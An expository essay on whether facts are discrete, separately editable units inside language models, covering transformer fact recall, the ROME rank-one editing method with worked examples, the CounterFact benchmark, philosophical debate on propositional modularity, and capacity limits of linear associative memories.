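# Whether facts are discrete, separately editable units inside language models

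## Triples, edits and the parts of a transformer

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it answers one factual question differently. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. It learns facts from its training text, which doesn't list them separately. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a country elects a new head of state. Retraining the model is expensive, so researchers look for ways to alter a small part of it and leave the rest alone. Most of this work writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, as in (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris), and an edit replaces the object. Writing facts this way does not show that the network contains anything corresponding to a triple, or that one triple can be changed without changing others.

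### Where the triple comes from

The triple format comes from databases. According to the metadata organisation Dublin Core, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published its first recommendation for the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a general data format, in 1999. In W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts*, the core of RDF is still a set of triples, each with a subject, a predicate (the relation) and an object.

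Wikidata, the open knowledge base that volunteers have built since 2012, follows the same plan. Every entity has a number (the writer Douglas Adams is Q42) and a page of statements about it. The University of Edinburgh's *Getting started* guide gives "Leith – is located in – Edinburgh" as an example. By early 2025 Wikidata had about 1.65 billion statements. These facts are separate, so a volunteer can replace the object of one statement without changing any other. But the triple is only part of a full statement. Library Carpentry's *Underlying concepts of Wikidata* calls the triple the "claim", to which a full statement adds references, a rank that can mark the claim as outdated, and qualifiers, which are properties of the claim itself. Research on editing has mostly used the claim without these additions.

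Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) brought the triple to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, which tested how much of a knowledge base a model could reproduce without further training. They wrote one template per relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", filled in the subject, left the object blank and had the model rank every word in a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000 as a candidate for the gap. They counted a model as knowing (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it correctly filled the gap in "Dante was born in ___". Their largest set of facts came from Wikidata and covered 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. BERT-large, the best model they tried, did about as well as a knowledge base that conventional software had extracted from text known to contain the facts, but it did very poorly on some relations, particularly those that link many subjects to many objects.

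This definition is about behaviour, so a model can meet it whether "Florence" is stored in one dedicated place or produced by weights that also serve thousands of other facts. An early sign also suggested that the analogy with a database was loose. A Wikidata statement stays the same however a question is worded, but some templates worked better than others for the same relation and the same model. Petroni and colleagues therefore treated their results as a lower bound on what the models know.

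### One prompt through a transformer

Before a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes as commonly occurring word segments. A frequent word such as "is" is often a single token, while rarer names are split into several. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, give the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" as "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". If each of the other words is one token, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has ten tokens.

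The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the ten vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that appears in much of this research, has 48 layers. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Every layer updates the hidden state by adding two contributions to it:

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the hidden state of token i after layer l, a(i, l) comes from attention and m(i, l) comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens, and it moves it in one direction, from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layer transforms each token's vector separately:

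m(i, l) = W₂ σ(W₁ γ(a(i, l) + h(i, l−1)))

W₁ and W₂ are matrices learned in training, γ rescales the vector, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the editing method ROME, treats W₂ as a memory in which the vector that enters is a key and the vector that comes out is the value stored under that key.

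Because attention flows one way, the last token of the subject's name is the first position where the whole name is available, so it tends to have a special role. At "E", the network has processed only "The E", which could begin almost anything. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues point out that a model cannot attach facts about Seattle to "Space" in "Space Needle", because the text may continue as "Space Jam". But a model may already have enough to identify the Eiffel Tower after "The", "E" and "iff", and Meng and colleagues found that in a prompt about Windows Media Player, the word "Windows" mattered for recalling Microsoft and the last words of the name did not.

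*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps by which a model recalls a fact. The study used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and about as many for GPT-J, a 28-layer model. First, the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state of the last subject token. When the researchers converted that hidden state directly into words, the top results for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the higher layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Next, information about the relation ("is in the city of" in the running example) reaches the last token of the prompt. Then attention in the upper layers extracts the fitting attribute from the subject's hidden state and carries it to that last token. The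 researchers inferred this order by blocking attention at chosen layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked at earlier layers.

After the final layer, the network uses the hidden state of the last token, "of", to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *Recall and regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-2 XL gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93 after nearly the same prompt, "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The post then uses causal tracing, which corrupts part of a prompt and restores hidden states one at a time to see which of them bring back the right answer. Adding noise to the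 word "Eiffel" cut the probability of "Paris" to about 0.1. Restoring a hidden state helped most at the last token of "Eiffel" in roughly layers 10 to 20, and at the last token of the prompt from about layer 30 onwards. This fits the account of Geva and colleagues fairly well, except that the decisive token here comes before the name is complete.

The roles of MLP and attention layers in recalling facts vary between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and confirmed the large role of early MLP layers in the GPT and LLaMA families. In models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers did. Most of the well-known results about where facts are located come from the GPT family, so they may not apply to other families.

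### The editing task

An editing task starts from a model f with parameters θ, a triple (s, r, o) that the model reproduces, and a new object o*. The aim is to find new parameters θ′ that satisfy two conditions:

f(x; θ′) = o* for every prompt x that asks for the object of (s, r)

f(x′; θ′) = f(x′; θ) for every other prompt x′

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, gave an early formal version of the editing task. In one of their examples, a model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia, and they wanted to change the answer to Windhoek. The edited model should prefer the new answer "while keeping all other predictions unchanged". In the same section, they grant that a model's knowledge is opaque, "being stored non-locally across a large number of parameters and architectural components".

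These two statements can both be true. The task constrains what the model outputs, and a network that spreads each fact over many weights might still allow a clean change to one output, though it is not obvious that it would. De Cao and colleagues give a practical reason for the strict condition, which has little to do with how networks store facts. Engineers may have tested a production model's predictions extensively, and they do not want an edit to disturb them. Since nobody can check every other prediction, the researchers required the edited model's output probabilities on a finite sample of prompts to stay within a small margin of the original ones. They measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution lies from another.

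Just before the formal definition, the same paper gives a looser one, under which an answer may change if the input is "influenced by one of the revised facts". If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" could then change too. The formal definition extends the edit only to paraphrases. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) reintroduce the wider idea as "portability", which covers aliases, reversed relations and causal consequences of the edit, and note that many studies leave it out. The RippleEdits and MQuAKE datasets consist of questions about such consequences. The standard task therefore assumes that facts are discrete units, so that one can change while all the others stay the same.

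### Three scores and the CounterFact dataset

Researchers usually score an edit on three sets of prompts, though the names of the scores vary from paper to paper.

| Prompts | De Cao and colleagues | Meng and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited prompt | Success rate | Efficacy | Reliability |
| Paraphrases of it | Equivalence accuracy | Generalization | Generalization |
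| Prompts that the edit should not affect | Retain accuracy | Specificity | Locality |

Many of the published numbers come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from Wikidata entities and an existing collection of paraphrased prompts. It has 21,919 records, and the new object in each is false. Record 1067, for example, changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. Meng and colleagues chose false objects because these usually have a low probability before the edit. Earlier benchmarks often tested changes that already had a high probability under the model, which made editing look easier than it is.

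The efficacy test uses the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and the edit passes if the model now gives "Glasgow" a higher probability than "Ankara". The generalization test makes the same comparison on two paraphrases, one of which is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The specificity test uses ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other organisations that really are in Ankara, including the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and the football club Gençlerbirliği. The model must still give "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow" on these prompts. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because they expected similar subjects to have hidden states that lie close together, which would make these neighbours the most likely to change by accident.

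That choice affects the results considerably. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on the new statement, gave GPT-2 XL a perfect efficacy score on CounterFact and 87.9% on paraphrases, but specificity fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. On zsRE, an older question-answering dataset where the control question is about a randomly chosen fact, fine-tuning lowered specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The edits in the two datasets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but Meng and colleagues conclude that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage to the model. A claim that everything else stayed the same seems to mean little unless one knows which other things the researchers checked.

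The CounterFact scores are also more lenient than the formal task, because they compare two candidate words and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. If the edited model placed the Turkish Red Crescent in Istanbul, the edit would still pass as long as "Ankara" ranked above "Glasgow". The specificity score also doesn't compare the edited model with the original, unlike the scores of De Cao and colleagues and Ren and colleagues. The unedited GPT-2 XL gets 22.2% on efficacy and only 78.1% on specificity, because on the remaining specificity prompts it already ranked the wrong city, person or language higher.

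CounterFact is still widely used. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) presents the same three comparisons as the standard protocol, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) reports runs of 2,000 sequential edits on CounterFact.

Each record also has prompts for longer passages, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by restaurants including". Meng and colleagues compare the vocabulary of the resulting text with that of Wikipedia articles about things that share the new object, so a passage about Scottish pubs would count in the edit's favour. This comparison partly tests the consequences of the move, but only through word counts. Other facts about the university are not tested, because the neighbourhood prompts change the subject and keep the relation. An edit that garbled Gazi University's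 founding year, its rector's name and the subjects it teaches could still get full marks on all three scores.

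## What it would mean for a network to hold facts separately

The standard editing task assumes that a model's facts are separate, but "separate" can mean at least four things. A network's facts could be separate in some of these senses and not in others, so each sense needs its own test.

1. Each fact has its own place in the weights. It would count against this if the weights that matter for the Eiffel Tower's location mattered just as much for many unrelated facts.
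2. One fact can change while the others stay as they were. This is the core of functional discreteness, which also covers adding a fact, removing it, and using it while others stay idle. It would count against this if every change that moved the tower to Rome, however carefully chosen, also altered answers that have nothing to do with the move. The failure of a single editing method is weaker evidence, since another method might do better.
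3. One stored copy serves every phrasing and every use. It would count against this if an edit changed the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" but the model still recommended the tower to visitors to Paris.
4. It is clear what counts as one fact. It would count against this if careful people disagreed about whether "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is a further fact or part of the same one, and nothing in the network settled the matter.

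One of the first two can hold without the other. Suppose a machine has to remember two prices, 7 and 3, and stores their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. Each stored number depends on both prices. To raise the first price to 8, someone can add 1 to both stored numbers, making them 11 and 5. Half their sum is then 8, and half their difference is still 3. Items can therefore share all of their storage and still be changed one at a time, provided someone knows the right combination of changes.

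Conversely, items that are stored separately are not always safe to change one at a time. MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing infections, kept its knowledge as separate if-then rules, with numbers for how strongly the evidence supported each conclusion. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, an older paper that went online in 2013, distinguishes syntactic modularity, roughly that rules are separate items on a list, from semantic modularity, roughly that each rule keeps its meaning whatever the other rules are. The paper argues that semantic modularity is a reasonable assumption when reasoning is certain but rarely holds under uncertainty. In MYCIN, it would require pieces of evidence to be independent in ways that practical problems seldom allow, and it would restrict how the rules could link up. For example, if fever and chills nearly always occur together, having a rule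 for each counts much of the same evidence twice, so adding the second rule makes the first one too strong.

### Propositional modularity

Philosophers had a similar dispute about human beliefs about thirty years before researchers began to edit language models. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) described what ordinary talk of belief assumes and asked whether a neural network could satisfy that assumption, which they called propositional modularity. It has three parts. On this view, beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. They are semantically interpretable, meaning that each is a belief that something is the case, and people use that content to predict one another's behaviour. They also play a causal role in producing other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour.

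Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They allow that Henry must know a good deal about cars, keys and refrigerators to have this belief at all, and that learning where the keys are may lead him to further beliefs, for instance that they are not in his jacket. They claim only that, on the common-sense view, someone with that background can gain or lose one belief on its own.

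Discreteness also applies to which beliefs a person uses in an inference. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but common sense assumes there is a fact about which one he used, even if he used both. Many older models of memory fit this assumption well. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, so a researcher can delete one node or check which nodes a search activated.

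Ramsey and colleagues then argued that if a certain kind of neural network is the right account of human memory, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not argue that the networks are the right account. Philosophers call the view that beliefs do not exist eliminativism.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

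As an example, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate.

| Subject | Code | Predicate | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 11000011 | have fur | 00001111 |
| Cats | 11001100 | have paws | 00110011 |
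| Fish | 11110000 | have legs | 00111100 |
| | | have fleas | 00111111 |
| | | have scales | 00110000 |
| | | have fins | 00001100 |
| | | have gills | 00000011 |
| | | have eggs (Network B only) | 11001000 |

Ten of the propositions were true, such as "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have fins". The researchers used backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B in the same way on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

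Network B had learned one more proposition than Network A, but Ramsey and colleagues found no part of it that represented the addition. The two networks' weights differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to individual propositions. Within each network, every answer depended on many weights that also contributed to other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that such networks contain nothing that could count as a separate belief, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a role in a given computation. They added that any number of further networks could be trained on slightly longer or shorter lists, and all would store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that made this so.

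I think the experiment supports less than this.

Two networks trained separately usually have different weights even when their training lists are identical, because training normally starts from random values. The widespread differences between A and B are therefore weak evidence about where "Fish have eggs" is stored. An editor also needs to know whether a trained network can be changed in a way that alters one answer and no others.

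Such a change exists for "Fish have eggs" in Network B because the code for "have eggs" begins with two ones, where every other predicate has zeros. The two input units for those positions are off for the other 16 propositions, so the eight weights from them to the hidden units don't affect those answers. Someone could reset these eight weights so that "Fish have eggs" produced the same hidden activity as "Fish have legs", which the network classifies as false. That would flip the answer about eggs and leave the other 16 unchanged.

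This is an accident of the coding. It doesn't give the fact a place entirely of its own, because the answer also depends on the weights for "fish", and the same eight weights would affect "Dogs have eggs". There is no similar shortcut for "Dogs have fur", because its input units all serve other propositions too. But the example shows that one fact can be changed cleanly even in a network that has no visible part for each fact.

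The codes also follow a simple rule. A proposition about dogs or cats is true if its predicate code has four or more ones and false if it has two, and for fish the reverse holds. This rule fits all 16 of Network A's propositions, as well as two that were not in its training set and that it judged correctly, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Ramsey and colleagues cite those two to show that the network could generalise. Network A may have learned something close to this one rule, in which case it had little need to store 16 separate items. Many of the facts in editing datasets can't be derived from a general rule. For example, a model that correctly places Gazi University in Ankara has probably stored something specific to that fact. Network A and the other networks in the paper, which Ramsey and colleagues call "tiny toys", are therefore a poor guide to how a language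 model stores arbitrary facts.

### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues answered several objections in the same paper, including that the networks might store propositions separately in a way nobody had noticed. A computer can scatter a document across its memory so that an observer would struggle to find any given sentence, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. They conceded that they could not rule out such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they left it to their critics to show that one was likely.

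Other critics proposed that the belief is the pattern of activity in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units of Network A take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last while nobody is using them. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has at most one activity pattern at a time, and only while it is processing the relevant input. The critics then suggested that the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but held that in a distributed network one disposition is "functionally inseparable" from another. This step matters most for editing. It is also the weakest, because it infers inseparable effects from shared weights, and the two prices above share all of their storage but can each change alone.

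In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) attacks much the same step. In Egan's restatement, the network has no discrete parts that represent individual propositions, so the representation of a particular proposition cannot cause anything in it. Common sense holds that particular beliefs do cause things, so if human minds are networks of this kind, common sense is false. Egan grants that many networks lack discrete parts, but argues that a representation spread over many weights can still have effects and that Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it can't.

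Egan also argues that items can have separate functions without being separate in whatever underlies them. Egan's example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics, although Egan suggests the chemical structure behind it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. The general point doesn't depend on this example, which is a weak one because biochemists in the 1950s had traced the disease to a discrete chemical change, a single altered amino acid in haemoglobin.

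Egan argues more broadly that the concept of belief implies nothing about internal architecture. Children of six or seven attribute beliefs competently, and there is no evidence that they have any view of how the mind realises them. Common sense requires only internal states with the right causes and effects, so only something as strange as Martians steering people's bodies by remote control would refute it. Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, reaches a similar view through a dilemma. On a weak reading, propositional modularity requires only that some kind of machinery produce separate beliefs, and no discovery about networks is likely to refute that. On a strong reading, the machinery itself must be modular. Networks could refute this, but Bogdan sees no good evidence that common sense ever assumed it.

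These replies seem to me persuasive about the concept of belief.

They are less help to an editor, who has to choose new values for particular weights. Someone can remark that Henry has forgotten where the keys are without having to make that change in Henry's brain. Egan notes that adjusting a distributed network's weights can change what it represents. Most of the problem in knowledge editing is working out how to do this for a given proposition, which Egan says may not be obvious.

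Egan also observes that people rarely lose beliefs one at a time. A man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also stops believing that he unplugged something, or that callers cannot reach him. An editing task that requires every other answer to stay the same is therefore stricter than the common-sense view of human belief.

An actual distributed network that keeps its items apart would be better evidence that this is possible, and Forster and Saidel (1994) offered one in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that activating the units and connections behind one representation also activates every other representation that uses them, and they presented a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. A counterexample of this kind works only if the same representation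 is both spread over shared weights and separately active. The eight weights for eggs in Network B would not qualify, since no other trained proposition uses them. Even a successful counterexample shows only that such networks are possible, and leaves open whether ordinary training produces them.

The philosopher Andy Clark tried to defend the idea that particular beliefs cause particular acts without looking for separate parts. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich describes Clark's test, on which a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies with the case of Clouseau. If Clouseau inferred the lie from his belief about the train, he might well have reached the same conclusion without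 that belief, by remembering that the hotel was closed. The test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause. The same difficulty affects experiments on language models. If researchers disable one route to an answer and the model still gives that answer, it may have been using the disabled route until another took over.

By then Stich had also come to doubt eliminativism itself, because he thought beliefs could exist even if a theory about them was badly wrong. Ramsey moved the other way, arguing in 2007 that networks of this sort contain no inner representations at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*. The encyclopedia's entry on connectionism records the more practical objection that simple feed-forward networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so a network adequate for human thought may have what they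 lack.

### Connections between features, or paths to an answer

Researchers can now examine far larger networks, and some describe facts in a way that makes Egan's suggestion precise. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat a fact as a connection between features. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states that the model uses to represent a thing or a property, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In their idealised case, each feature corresponds to a single neuron. The first matrix of an MLP layer combines "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one neuron for the bridge, and the nonlinear function passes the signal on only if it is strong enough. A single large weight in the second matrix encodes the fact by connecting that neuron to another for "in San Francisco".

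A network like that would come close to satisfying all four claims. The fact has a location, an editor can change it without changing others, and one fact is clearly defined as one link between two features. Any phrasing that activates the feature for the bridge would use the same weight. But the link runs in one direction, so a question that starts from San Francisco and asks for its famous orange bridge would need another link.

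Beckmann and Queloz add that real features rarely line up with single neurons. Models appear to represent more features than they have neurons in a layer by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The second matrix then turns the direction for the bridge into a mixture, perhaps 0.9 times the direction for San Francisco, 1.0 times the one for "completed in 1937" and 0.8 times the one for "designed by Joseph Strauss". Each connection is now spread across many weights that also serve other connections, much as in Network A. But a connection between two directions is still definite, and the right combination of small changes could remove it, as with the two prices. This works less cleanly the more the directions overlap, because overlap produces cross-talk from other stored facts.

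Some facts may also need more than one link. For example, the bridge was not in San Francisco in 1900. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a feature for that year might suppress the usual link, but they know of no test of this idea.

ICLR Blogposts' *A Philosophy of Model Editing* rejects the language of storage: "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." On this account, when a model names Rome as the capital of Italy, its layers carry the hidden state along a path that reliably ends in the region for "Rome", rather than retrieving a stored answer. An edit reshapes the space so that the path ends somewhere else. A local edit affects a small neighbourhood of similar prompts, while an edit to a relation such as country and capital can change many answers at once. The post also argues that networks encode knowledge redundantly across many layers, so one update rarely closes every path to the old answer.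 It therefore compares forgetting in a network to suppression, and uses this to explain why the old fact often comes back after an edit.

Taken literally, the slogan overstates the contrast. A path exists only while the model is processing a prompt, but the model can name Italy's capital whenever someone asks. Something lasting must therefore produce the path, and only the weights last between prompts. The post is a conceptual essay, but its claim about redundant paths can be tested against the idealised picture of a single weight. If one connection holds the bridge's location, cutting it should stop the model from answering "San Francisco" to any question about where the bridge is. If several paths lead to San Francisco, the model should still give that answer to some of those questions after the cut.

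## A rank-one edit and the weights that facts share

Most editing methods change one matrix, or a few of the same kind, rather than looking for every path to an answer. They treat each matrix as a memory that returns a stored vector when given the right input. This account is simple enough to work through by hand. It shows how an edit can change one fact without changing others that use the same weights, and when that stops being possible.

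### Many pairs in one matrix

A linear associative memory holds pairs of vectors, each made up of a key k and a value v, in a single matrix W. Multiplying W by a key should return its value. Kohonen and Anderson each described memories of this kind in 1972. The simplest recipe multiplies each value, written as a column, by its key, written as a row, and adds up the resulting matrices:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

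Each product is a matrix of full size, so nearly every pair contributes to nearly every weight. If the keys have length 1, looking up the first one gives

Wk₁ = v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + … + (kₙ·k₁)vₙ

Here v₁ is the right answer and everything after it is cross-talk. The cross-talk is zero if all the keys are at right angles to one another, but if each key has d numbers, at most d keys can meet that condition.

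Overlapping keys need not cause errors if W is chosen to minimise the total squared error over all pairs, instead of being the plain sum. This least-squares matrix returns every value exactly as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. Meng and colleagues model W₂, the second matrix of an MLP layer, as a least-squares memory. This is an idealisation, since training reduces errors in predicting text and never solves the least-squares problem directly.

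### How ROME writes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes an edit in three steps. Suppose the aim is to make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by changing one MLP layer in the middle of the network.

The editor first finds the key, k*, by running the model on text that ends with the subject's name and recording the vector that enters W at the last token of the name. This vector varies slightly with the text before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 random openings that the model generates, each two to ten tokens long.

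The second step finds the value, v*. With the model's weights held fixed, an optimiser searches for a vector that would make the model answer "Rome" if the MLP layer produced it at that token instead of its usual output. The objective also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as the same kind of thing.

The third step writes the pair into the matrix:

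W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The column vector v* − Wk* is the correction needed in the output for the Eiffel Tower. The row vector, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ divided by a number, determines which inputs receive that correction. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all stored keys. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that occur while the model processes a sample of Wikipedia text.

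Multiplying W′ by k* returns v* exactly. For any other key k, the output changes by p(v* − Wk*), where

p = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Every other stored fact therefore receives the same correction, scaled by its own p, the fraction of the edit that leaks to it. If W was the least-squares matrix to begin with, W′ has the smallest total squared error on the stored pairs among all matrices that return v* for k*. C⁻¹ achieves this by turning the row vector away from directions that many stored keys use. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* writes the ROME update without C and concludes that it has no explicit way to preserve other facts, but C provides one.

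C protects only facts whose keys differ from the edited fact's key. Attention passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so the words "is in the city of" cannot affect the hidden state at "Tower". The tower's height and architect therefore share a key with its location. Only the penalty in the second step protects these other facts about the tower, and it uses a single prompt.

### Two keys, then three

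Suppose each key has two numbers. The key for the Eiffel Tower is k₁ = (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is k₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the edit is at k₁.

If C is the identity matrix, the row vector is k₁, and 60% of the change leaks to the Louvre fact (k₁·k₂ = 0.6), which the edit was not meant to alter. Replacing v₁ in the plain sum, the obvious way to edit that kind of memory, has the same effect.

The true C for these two keys gives a different row vector:

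C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ = [1.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64]

C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75)

Its product with k₁ is 1, so the edit takes full effect, and its product with k₂ is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, so the output for the Louvre doesn't change. The second number in the Eiffel Tower's key is zero, so the second column of W doesn't affect the location recalled for the tower. The edit changes that column anyway, to cancel the effect that changing the first column has on the Louvre. For the same reason, one of the two prices stored as a sum and a difference could be changed without changing the other.

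Adding Notre-Dame with the key k₃ = (0.8, 0.6) changes C to [2, 0.96; 0.96, 1]. The row vector, divided by its product with k₁, becomes (1, −0.96). The leak is 0.6 − 0.768 = −0.168 to the Louvre and 0.8 − 0.576 = 0.224 to Notre-Dame.

No cleverer edit can avoid this, because the third key is a mixture of the other two:

k₃ = 0.35k₁ + 0.75k₂

Because k₃ = 0.35k₁ + 0.75k₂ and matrix multiplication is linear, any change D to W must satisfy Dk₃ = 0.35Dk₁ + 0.75Dk₂. An edit that makes the full correction at k₁ and leaves the output for k₂ unchanged therefore moves the output for k₃ by 35% of the correction.

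| How the edit treats the other keys | Row vector | Leak to k₂ | Leak to k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (C = identity) | (1, 0) | 60% | 80% |
| Leaves k₂ unchanged | (1, −0.75) | 0% | 35% |
| Leaves k₃ unchanged | (1, −1.33) | −47% | 0% |
| Uses C from all three keys | (1, −0.96) | −17% | 22% |

The last row has the smallest sum of squared leaks, which is the quantity the ROME formula minimizes. In general, if each key in a memory has d numbers, leak-free edits can be guaranteed for at most d facts.

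### Why a leak need not change an answer

A language model ranks candidate words by their scores, so an output vector can move without changing the answer. The decoding margin determines how far it can move. Suppose each output of the small memory is a pair of scores, one for Paris and one for Rome, and all three landmarks start in Paris. Notre-Dame starts with a Paris score of 1.1 because its key is a mixture of the other two landmarks' keys (0.35 + 0.75 = 1.1).

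| | Scores before (Paris, Rome) | After the edit with C = identity | After the edit with C from all three keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| Louvre | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.40, 0.60 | 1.17, −0.17 |
| Notre-Dame | 1.10, 0.00 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.22 |

With C set to the identity, the edit changes the answer for all three landmarks to Rome. With C computed from all three keys, only the answer for the Eiffel Tower changes, even though any edit must change the memory's numerical output for at least one of the other two landmarks. The three facts share the memory's four weights, so this example shows that answers can be edited separately even when the stored facts cannot.

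The edit still reduces Notre-Dame's margin from 1.10 to about 0.65, and a few more edits like this one would eliminate the margin. The edit would get a perfect score on CounterFact's specificity test, but the drop would show up under the stricter condition of De Cao and colleagues.

### How many facts fit

A memory can hold far more facts than its keys have dimensions, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the alternatives. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved this in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* for keys and values that point in random directions. A d × d matrix stores only d associations when the keys are at right angles, but a plain sum of associations with random keys stores about d², up to logarithmic factors, so capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. An MLP layer with m hidden units likewise stores about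 md. Their experiments on trained memories agreed with both results.

The proof for a single matrix assumes that no two keys share an answer. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity may fall as low as d when keys do share answers. Lists of real facts routinely violate this assumption, since many landmarks, for example, are in Paris.

In May 2026, two groups independently arrived at the exact limit on how many associations a single matrix can store, and one of them has since proved it. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, show that when d is large, some matrix retrieves all n associations if d² is above 2n log n, and no matrix does if d² is below it. The logarithm arises because the right answer must outscore the highest-scoring wrong answer. The right answer scores around 1, while the wrong answers have random scores that typically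 deviate from zero by about √n/d. The largest of n such scores is roughly √(2n log n)/d, which reaches 1 when d² = 2n log n.

For d = 1,000, the formula allows about 46,500 associations in a million weights. The plain sum does worse: Barnfield and colleagues prove that it works when d² exceeds 8n log n, which allows about 13,000 associations in the same matrix. To reach the true limit, they use most of the matrix as a plain sum and a small block to correct the associations that come out wrong. Past the limit, retrieval degrades gradually. The right answer may no longer rank first, but it can still rank above most of the wrong ones.

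Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reached the same threshold through a simplified problem in which each key has its own set of rival answers. In their experiments, memories of moderate size held somewhat more than the formula predicts. The plain sum holds fewer facts than the optimal matrix because it gives correct answers widely varying scores, some far higher than necessary and others too low. The optimal matrix puts each correct score just above the level that the strongest rival reaches. This stores facts efficiently but probably makes them harder to edit, because a memory filled to its limit has almost no margin left to absorb a leak.

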